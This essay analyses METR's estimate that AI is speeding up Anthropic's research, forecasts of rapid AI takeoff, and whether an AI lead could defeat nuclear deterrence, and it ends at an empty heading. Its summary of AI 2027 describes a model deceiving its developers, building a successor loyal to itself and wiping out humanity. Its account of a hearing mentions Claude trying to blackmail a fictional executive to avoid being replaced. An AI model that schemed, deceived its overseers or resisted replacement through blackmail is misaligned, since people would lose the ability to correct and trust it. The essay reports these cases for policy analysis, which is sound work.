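METR staff worked inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR took no payment for the work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI.

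The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the treatment of the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with no change in the pace before or after, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation. A single jump would matter much less, because a leader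 would gain from it only once.

METR was confident that growth in training compute didn't explain the faster pace, and it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up from AI at 1.7.

Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company trying to protect its *L* would make such redactions, but they leave everyone else less sure of *s*.

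### Twice as fast overall means much more than twice as fast per researcher

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a much larger speed-up in research labour. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) A model's capability depends on both training compute and methods, and compute was growing no faster than before. So if the pace of overall progress doubled, methods must have improved something like two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of that, or roughly four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the new pace, so she guesses that the labour speed-up is now about ten times.

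Consistent with this, Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, although such reports aren't strong evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that readers could learn little from the company's staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at answering such questions.

The right figure to use in the formula is that for overall progress, which is about two and turns a six-month lead into one year. Mistakenly using twelve would give a lead of six years.

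In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson revisits his work on the feedback loop in light of METR's findings. He argues that these findings rule out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, because progress had roughly doubled while the supply of compute grew no faster than before. They don't rule out a later shortage of compute for experiments, which he always thought more plausible. He now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than he used to, but says it "could go either way". Even if *r* is below 1, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster.

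### Google DeepMind's two answers

Google DeepMind had reported the opposite in October. The safety report for one of its models, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI was writing most of Google's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

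On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab might need a lot of help from AI just to keep progressing at its old rate. The lab may also have sped up since it wrote the October report. But the October finding deserves more weight, because the report drew on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu's description would cover almost any serious use of AI in research. That finding suggests that Anthropic's figure may not hold for the whole industry.

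### Longer tasks, but not every kind

METR's other evidence is the "time horizon" of AI models, the length of tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. It was around an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

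The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also calculated that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

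Nearly all of this comes from tasks that a computer can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. If choosing what to study stays hard to automate, it could be the kind of bottleneck in Kwa's example.

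Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the horizons badly overstate what models can do at work. He compared estimates based on METR's tasks with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, requiring an 80 per cent success rate. For the same models, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. This comparison is a serious challenge to anyone who reads 27 hours as a day or more of ordinary office work. It bears less directly on METR's finding at Anthropic, which concerns how fast models improved. Naam had little data from Anthropic, and he blames the company for not publishing it.

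### What forecasters made of it

Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

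They based their 2027 date on several estimates. Extending the recent trend in models' research judgement gives July or September 2027, while extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, gives February 2027, or somewhat later if they also assume only a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The group names METR's report as its biggest reason for changing its mind. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4 per cent. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable trends was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their own AI 2027 scenario. The group was right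 to take such a large surprise seriously, but its forecast moved so far on one heavily redacted report that another report could move it back.

Paul Christiano did much to make slow takeoff the working assumption, but he now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects progress to take much longer. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

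### America's lead over China

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap that ranged from four to fourteen months. The table multiplies those leads by four possible speed-ups. The first two come from METR, the threefold speed-up is the top of the range Davidson expects even without an intelligence explosion, and the tenfold speed-up is Aschenbrenner's assumption.

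| American lead | *s* = 1.4 | *s* = 1.9 | *s* = 3 | *s* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months | 40 months |
| 7 months | 10 months | 13 months | 21 months | 70 months |
| 14 months | 20 months | 27 months | 42 months | 140 months |

Each entry is the American lead when China reaches the threshold, measured by how long it would take to close at the ordinary rate of progress. These gaps are too large because the calculation assumes that Chinese developers get no help from AI until then. But the true lead today may be longer than seven months, because Epoch AI compared released models and American companies have stronger unreleased ones.

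The gap between American and Chinese models also varies by skill. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing office, found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's best model lagged furthest behind American ones in software engineering and hacking. Software engineering is a large part of AI research, so Chinese companies may take longer to automate research than their average scores suggest.

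At the speed METR measured, a seven-month lead becomes about thirteen months. American research would have to run at about 34 times its normal speed, while China's did not speed up at all, to turn seven months into 20 years, the low end of Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison. If China then stole a month-old copy of the weights, the lead would shrink to less than three years.

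## Would such a lead defeat a rival that has nuclear weapons?

An American lead equal to thirteen months of ordinary progress would be useful in any war, but it might not let the United States dictate terms to China, because China could still destroy American cities.

A lead in AI becomes a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power only if four conditions hold. The lead must be large enough for the leader to produce weapons or wealth that the rival can't match. The leader must turn that lead into working equipment, or into far more industry, before the rival catches up. In the meantime, the rival must neither copy the technology nor interrupt the work. And when the leader acts, any second strike with the rival's surviving nuclear weapons must do less damage than the leader is willing to accept.

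A very large lead would make everything else easier. But the longer the leader spends building weapons, the more time the rival has to steal its AI, sabotage the project or develop similar AI on its own.

### Why nuclear weapons are a hard case

The political scientist James Fearon makes the fullest sceptical case in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's point that a country with nuclear weapons can devastate its enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it fairly safe from invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make North Korea give up its own.

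Fearon compares war before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side tends to win, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about what is at stake. To avoid competing this way, a country with superior AI would have to destroy its rival's weapons before they were fired (strategists call this a "splendid first strike") or protect itself almost perfectly from any that survived.

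### RAND's "wonder weapon"

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, brought the possibility of such a breakthrough to a Senate subcommittee. His testimony drew on a RAND paper of the same name that he had written a month earlier with Joel Predd. The five problems are that AGI might:

1. suddenly give one country a decisive "wonder weapon";
2. shift the balance of power more broadly as armed forces adopt it, for instance by helping those who search for targets more than those who hide them;
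3. help nonexperts to make dangerous weapons;
4. act in the world as an independent agent, possibly beyond human control;
5. make conflict more likely simply because countries are racing to get it.

Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of humans. His example of a wonder weapon was a "splendid first cyber strike", carried out by an AI so good at finding and exploiting holes in the enemy's defences that the enemy could not retaliate with a cyberattack. He warned that such an advantage could upset the military balance in important regions, speed up the race and create new risks of proliferation. In a video for RAND, Mitre recommended that the government look for paths to a wonder weapon by giving military operators the models, networks and computing power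 to experiment.

His example uses the language of nuclear strategy to describe preventing digital retaliation. A country that had lost all its cyberweapons could still launch nuclear missiles. Much of the longer list that Amadori and colleagues compiled from the RAND paper and Aschenbrenner's essays has the same limitation. The list includes coordinated drone swarms and "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy. These might win a conventional war very quickly without making it safe to fight one against a nuclear power.

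An advantage in hacking may also be short-lived, because a software flaw is useless once the other side has patched it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, described the first-mover advantage as "significant but perishable" in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*.

In response to RAND's list, Fearon says he considers a wonder weapon and a wholesale shift in power too unlikely to justify an all-out arms race or a preemptive attack. He is more worried about terrorists who get help from AI. He takes no position on AI systems that act on their own.

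### Finding submarines and launchers

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed this problem in a podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, instruments that detect a steel hull's magnetic disturbance, and satellites used to look for wakes on the surface.

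In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale imagines large constellations of satellites that would search for submarines. Some would use radar to spot wakes in any weather. Others would use lidar, which measures depth with pulses of light and can detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface if the sky is clear. He concedes that satellites would reveal a submarine's position only temporarily, so underwater drones would have to follow it.

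Those drones are the weak part of the plan. Winter-Levy points out that most have little endurance and can't communicate far without giving away their position. The defender can sabotage sensors near its coast or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Fearon, citing a colleague's suggestion, adds that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, countries could move their missile submarines into large lakes. Submarines are not invulnerable, though. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, but it never came close to being able to sink them all at once.

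Mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles, look more vulnerable. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes an earlier proposal in which satellites would pass over the roads every 24 minutes and drones would help fill the gaps. AI could learn to recognise the vehicles from photographs of military parades, then search far more imagery than human analysts can. It wouldn't have to find each truck exactly, because in most public models the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be. The smaller that area is, the fewer warheads the attacker needs.

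The defender has cheap countermeasures, such as nets over roads, dummy trucks, tunnels and faster driving. None requires AI as good as the attacker's, but the defender has to know that it needs them. As Winter-Levy notes, a rival could see new satellites going up, but it might not notice that the United States had become much better at analysing data it already collected. I think such an unnoticed improvement is the most realistic way for a sudden advance in AI to create a dangerous opportunity, though it probably wouldn't expose the submarines as well.

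Silos are easy to find, but their missiles can launch within minutes of a warning. Pimpale suggests that submarines could fire missiles on low, fast trajectories that cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. He also expects better accuracy to allow much smaller warheads with little fallout, so that a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. He thinks leaders would find such a strike easier to order.

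### Attacking the chain of command and stopping missiles

An attacker might instead block the order to retaliate. A Lawfare article describes a hypothetical country with AGI throwing "100 million Alan Turings" at its adversaries' cyberdefences. Winter-Levy considers such a cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and the hardest to judge from outside. The American command network has more than 150 systems, and some countries' bunkers are 700 metres underground. A cyberattack would most likely delay the order, which helps only if the attacker can destroy the weapons before communications recover.

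Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leadership had been killed. Fearon expects countries to isolate their nuclear networks more thoroughly from outside computers as the threat grows, though he accepts that some communications must travel by radio.

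Missile defence would have to stop any missiles that survived an attack on the rival's arsenal. Long-range missiles travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and take less than 30 minutes to arrive, and cheap decoys can accompany the real warheads. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Pimpale's solution is to put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, as American planners proposed in the 1980s before giving up because of the cost.

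Even a perfect shield against missiles would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon suggests that countries could hide small nuclear devices inside an enemy's territory, perhaps by smuggling them along drug routes. He rejects the reply that AGI would detect the smuggling too, because people can't plan sensibly against a machine if they assume it has every power that physics allows. He proposes some limits on what AGI could do, such as being unable to predict a route that a general chooses by tossing a coin in private.

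### Six hundred warheads

Suppose a country has 600 usable warheads, a number chosen only for illustration. An attacker destroys 95 per cent of them on the ground and at sea, which leaves 30. The attacker's missile defence then stops 80 per cent of those. Six warheads still get through, even though the attacker has stopped 99 per cent of the arsenal.

For fewer than one of 600 warheads to arrive on average, the leading state's combined measures must stop more than 599 of them, or slightly over 99.8 per cent. If each warhead independently has a one-in-600 chance of arriving, there is still a 63 per cent chance that at least one does. For a 95 per cent chance that none arrives, the combined success rate must be about 99.99 per cent.

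In practice, surviving warheads would come in groups, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200. If the attacker were sure of destroying everything except one such submarine, and that submarine had a 3 per cent chance of escaping and firing everything it carries, the expected number of warheads to land with no missile defence would again be six. The actual number would be either zero or 200, so the average does not show the small risk of a very large catastrophe.

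We can't work out from the arithmetic how much damage a leader would accept. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale counts a strike as decisive if the attacker avoids "unacceptable damage", which could still allow some damage. Many academic strategists think that retaliation with even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would be so devastating that the rest of the calculation is pointless. American policy, however, has long been based on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that weapons which limit the damage are worth having. American threats also become more credible if a rival believes that the United States can limit its losses. AI could therefore strengthen the American position well before it reached 99.8 per cent.

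But a president would also have to believe the AI's estimate of a disarming strike's chance of success. Such a strike involves thousands of steps, and nobody can rehearse it against the real submarines, launchers and computer networks. Fearon doesn't see how AGI could work out a reliable probability of success under those conditions. More intelligence might improve a simulation of the strike, but the result would still depend on what the attacker knew about systems that its rival works hard to conceal. The difficulty of trusting the estimate is the best argument against a deliberate first strike, and it applies even if the estimate is right.

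### Could the leader build it all in time?

The plans above require enormous numbers of satellites, drones and interceptors. Fearon argues that building even a brilliantly designed weapon takes factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions, and that an army must make thousands more as it learns to use it. The people making those decisions have different interests and information, and better ideas don't remove the resulting disagreements. Winter-Levy expects testing, new doctrine and bureaucracy to delay the military use of AI even if the technology changes overnight, especially when a mistake could start a nuclear war.

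This objection has some historical support. Mitre, citing the political scientist Michael Horowitz, told the Senate that a country's ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than making the breakthrough first. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but by the Second World War the United States and Japan had the strongest carrier fleets. Electricity took decades to transform manufacturing because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and methods around electric motors. If AI follows this pattern, the country with the best model in a given month may gain less than a country that spreads slightly older models through its shipyards, factories and armed forces. China, which Aschenbrenner himself credited with building power capacity remarkably fast, could do well in such a contest.

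The reply is that AI, unlike earlier technologies, could do the work needed to adopt it. Pimpale argues that much of what makes military hardware slow and expensive to produce is desk work, including design, testing, contracts and compliance. A satellite's star tracker, for instance, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference comes from spreading the cost of research and testing over very few units. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots.

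Judging by his own figures, a tenfold saving would be difficult. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales for another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI eliminated all of those costs, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent.

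Pimpale's argument about missile defence has a similar problem. He starts with a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor, then shows that defence would become worthwhile if the interceptor cost $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction he predicts would only make the interceptor cost as much as the missile, and the attacker could still add cheap decoys.

The rival's costs would also fall. Chinese developers have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, while a constellation of satellites or interceptors usually takes years to build. If China reached the same level of AI seven months later and also made its missiles ten times cheaper, interceptors would again cost ten times as much as missiles. Pimpale's argument works best if the leader keeps its advantage in AI throughout construction.

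Aschenbrenner's answer is an industrial explosion, in which robot factories build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. If automated industry could build ten times faster than today's industry, it could do almost six years of construction in seven months, which would remove much of the objection about delay. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* illustrates the danger with a counterfactual about the 1950s. If the United States had acquired a mature long-range missile while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first. In fact, progress was slow enough that the Soviets had time to diversify their forces.

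The outcome depends on whether the leader can build faster than its rival can adapt. The evidence for a twofold speed-up at Anthropic concerns AI research. It doesn't show that anyone can build satellites or interceptors twice as fast, let alone ten times. A large programme to build them would also give the rival plenty of warning.

### Dominance that leaves deterrence intact

A country could become far more powerful without being able to disarm anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether the leader in AI could do this through economic growth alone. One of its arguments depends on superexponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising.

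If one of two equal-sized economies starts growing rapidly seven months before the other, the size of its lead depends on how fast both grow once they start. The leader's economy settles at 1.5 times the size of the follower's if both double every year, and at about 11 times if both double every two months. As with a lead in AI research, the ratio keeps rising only if growth keeps speeding up.

Even a very large economic advantage doesn't guarantee that a country can make a rival obey. Winter-Levy points out that the combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries still can't make it give way on the issues it cares about most. But most countries have no nuclear weapons, and nuclear powers don't risk destruction over every dispute. Fearon accepts that better AI could help a country take or defend territory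 that its rival doesn't consider vital. The leading country might also set the terms of trade, attract allies away from its rival and dominate countries that can't threaten it with retaliation. These gains would fall short of a decisive strategic advantage, but governments have fought hard for smaller ones.

The first country to reach AGI would not necessarily come out ahead. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, offers a framework for how the United States or China could gain or lose geopolitical power and influence. Mitre similarly expects influence to go to the countries that can manage the disruption AGI causes as well as exploit it.

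Deterrence might also survive in a more dangerous form. A government that fears losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack may build more warheads, authorize junior officers to launch them, or keep its missiles ready to fire on the first warning. Each of these steps makes a disarming strike less likely to succeed and an accidental war more likely. A government could take them because it believed a rival was about to gain a decisive lead, even if it was wrong.

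## How did fast-takeoff scenarios reach officials, and what did officials make of them?

Governments act on what their officials believe about a lead in AI, whether or not the lead would be decisive. By mid-2025, the vice president, a former White House adviser and members of Congress from both parties had heard the claim that superhuman AI might be only a few years away. The claim came from AI companies, a published scenario and witnesses at hearings.

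Aschenbrenner argued that AGI would arrive within a few years, that the United States had to build it before China did, and that people could lose control of it. Officials mostly didn't combine all three ideas. The idea that the United States had to beat China spread furthest, and many people who held it doubted the other two or said little about them.

### What the companies told the Biden White House

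Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's special adviser on AI, described his dealings with AI companies two months after leaving office, in The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (March 2025). He said the companies never lobbied him for particular policies, but told him that something very powerful was coming sooner than he thought and that he should make sure the government was ready. The closest they came to a specific request, he said, was asking for more electricity.

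Buchanan came to agree with much of this. He expected "extraordinarily capable" systems within a couple of years, probably during Donald Trump's presidency. He disliked the term AGI and doubted that a system able to do almost any cognitive task would arrive within four years, but he thought something like it would. He said trends he had followed in the White House convinced him that this was more than corporate hype.

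He also explained why officials had to rely so much on the companies. The Pentagon paid for much of the early work on nuclear weapons, radar and GPS, so the government understood those technologies and could steer them. But private investors paid for modern AI, so the people who knew most about its progress were also selling it, and officials had few independent ways to check what they said.

When Klein asked why the United States had to reach AGI before China, Buchanan quoted President Kennedy's 1962 argument that the country could help decide whether space became peaceful only if it was pre-eminent there. His practical examples were hacking and the analysis of satellite images, which the government collects faster than people can study them. An advantage in either would be valuable but would not amount to disarming a nuclear power. Buchanan could therefore argue for staying ahead without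 claiming that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world.

Buchanan wanted to spend the lead on safety and coordination, possibly including coordination with China, and he had flown to Geneva to discuss AI safety with Chinese officials. Klein objected that cutting a rival off from the world's most important chips was antagonistic and might make it compete harder. Before joining the government, Buchanan had studied how states misread each other's defensive moves. He answered that refusing to sell China the best chips was not a declaration of a cold war, but accepted that China might see it differently. He still worried about theft, and said that people from the companies would talk about their techniques at the right San Francisco house party.

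### AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and three co-authors published AI 2027, a detailed story about how an intelligence explosion might happen. They presented it as one plausible course of events, though its timeline was somewhat faster than several of them expected. Much of the plot concerns national security.

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each of its models to help build the next. China is short of chips, so it concentrates its researchers and much of its computing power at one guarded site. In early 2027 its spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model. The American president orders cyberattacks in response, which achieve little, and puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team. OpenBrain still has far more chips, but it is now only months ahead.

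As AI takes over the research, the fictional White House starts to worry that a six-month lead could leave a country defenceless and that AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. Officials plan to transfer computing power from OpenBrain's American competitors to OpenBrain. They also prepare for the possibility of attacking Chinese data centres.

In the autumn, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model is working against them, and a whistleblower tells the press. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using the model, with China about two months behind. The story then splits into two endings.

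In one ending, the committee carries on because it fears losing the lead. The model designs a successor that is loyal to the model instead of to people. The successor makes itself indispensable to the government, strikes a sham peace deal with its Chinese counterpart, and wipes out humanity in 2030. In the other ending, the committee slows down, discovers that the model has been deceiving its developers, and replaces it with systems whose reasoning people can follow. OpenBrain stays ahead in the meantime partly by taking over other companies' chips. The United States gets a superintelligence it can control, China's AI betrays the Chinese government, and a handful of Americans end up with enormous power.

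Aschenbrenner had already predicted Chinese theft of AI secrets, government involvement and an American lead measured in months. *AI 2027* added its main warning, that the United States could win the race and then lose everything to its own AI. But its happier ending also depends on an American lead, because the committee overseeing the AI can slow down only while China is behind. A reader who already feared China could therefore finish the story more convinced that the United States had to stay ahead.

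### Vance and Sacks

Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. He was speaking to the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, who had recently interviewed Kokotajlo. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He feared that if the United States paused and China didn't, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. He also thought the government was badly placed to offer moral leadership on AI, and he hoped the Catholic Church would provide it.

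The interview shows that the scenario reached Vice President Vance, but it is weak evidence that the scenario changed his mind or American policy. In February, before AI 2027 came out, he had told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Three months later he was willing to discuss losing control of AI, but he still doubted that the country could stop, because of competition with China. He didn't explain how the United States would benefit from building a system that nobody could control before China did.

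David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, rejected the idea of a rapid takeoff. In August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives", in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind, had been wrong. Instead, he said, the best models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were developing different strengths. He acknowledged that this could change.

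Sacks described the market accurately, and his argument ruled out an intelligence explosion that had already happened, but it couldn't rule out a later one. One would expect competing models to get similar scores while AI was contributing little to AI research. If AI makes the leader's research 10 per cent faster, a six-month lead grows to only 6.6 months, which would hardly show up on a benchmark. METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic from October 2025, two months after Sacks wrote.

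Sacks dismissed the timeline and the danger of losing control, but he remained as committed as Vance to beating China. Someone who thinks AI will improve gradually can still want the biggest market share, the best weapons and the most chips.

### The House China committee

On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party heard three witnesses on why American AI should lead. In the hearing's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), members of both parties agree about the AI race with China before any witness testifies. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, said the country was in "a new Cold War" and that leadership in AI might well determine the future balance of power. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* to explain AGI. He warned that China was trying to dominate the technology, and he wanted nobody, American or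 Chinese, to release AI until they knew it was safe.

Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, sounded the most like Aschenbrenner. He called for the urgency of the Manhattan Project and predicted that "the first country to reach ASI will likely emerge as the superpower" of this century. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official at the advocacy group AI Policy Network, distinguished a familiar contest with China for economic and military advantage from a race towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time" because people might lose control of the result. He wanted a classified programme to test AI for this risk, and a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close. He also warned that large numbers of brilliant AI systems designing missiles and missile defences could upset the strategic balance.

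Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the committee that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" could be built by late 2026 or early 2027. When Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, later asked whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI, Clark told him that extremely powerful systems were coming in about 18 months. LaHood thanked Clark and yielded the rest of his time.

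The date Clark gave has arrived. METR estimates that progress at his company has roughly doubled, which suggests he was right to expect something big, although a country of geniuses would presumably more than double it.

Other members connected the race to policies they already wanted. Moolenaar was promoting a bill to verify the location of exported chips. Torres defended tax credits for clean energy by saying that China had built more than 400 gigawatts of new electricity capacity in 2024, compared with just over 50 in the United States. Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, argued for apprenticeships and training in AI skills. Competition with China is a good argument for all of these, and a politician can use it without forming any view on when superintelligence will arrive. That probably explains much of why the idea of a race spread so easily.

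Members did discuss losing control of AI, usually when something specific prompted them. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude had tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Clark told him not to worry, because American companies do this kind of research and publish it, but Dunn said he wasn't sure he felt much better.

Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had scared many of his colleagues. He then asked whether focusing too much on safety could make the United States lose the race. Clark saw no trade-off so far and compared safety research to seat belts and airbags, which had helped carmakers sell more cars. The comparison works for reliability that customers will pay for, but it doesn't cover the central decision in AI 2027, where being safe means stopping for months while a rival catches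 up.

Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, agreed with Johnson that safety could slow the country down. He suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks, although Buchanan had discussed AI safety with Chinese officials in Geneva. Mahnken also worried about overconfidence. He said that if Chinese commanders trusted an AI's plan for taking Taiwan, it might be a great way for them "to not win a war but get into a war". Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican who had just called AI the Manhattan Project of his generation, replied that Americans had to be clear-eyed about AI too.

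Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most dangerous uses of AI. But he insisted that the United States had to win the race, because it would be hard for the country to set rules if it fell behind. His position is close to Aschenbrenner's plan for a deal with China after an American victory, and China would have as little reason to accept it.

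### Rehearsing the decision at RAND

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play senior officials in a crisis. Their staffs present options, a simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and the group recommends a course of action to the president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the "Two Moonshots" scenario.

The exercise begins with American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI, and it asks for direct government support. Participants therefore have to judge two technical claims, one about a rival's secret programme and one from a company with an obvious interest in being believed. They wanted the government to be able to assess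 such claims itself and to have a framework for working with AI companies as the technology became more powerful.

They also debated what was holding the companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations, and considered giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

Participants' larger disagreements depended on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. (Political scientists use "securitisation" for presenting an issue as a threat to a nation's survival so that exceptional measures seem justified.) The size of the advantage they expected also affected how seriously participants took options that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

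People who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China.

Six runs of one scenario can't predict what a real president would do. Its opening also makes the race hard to avoid, because participants learn about a Chinese crash programme before they discuss anything else. But since everyone faced the same invented facts, the exercises show more clearly than a hearing how a belief that coming first matters turns into a policy, though they don't show that any actual policy followed.

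### Mythos

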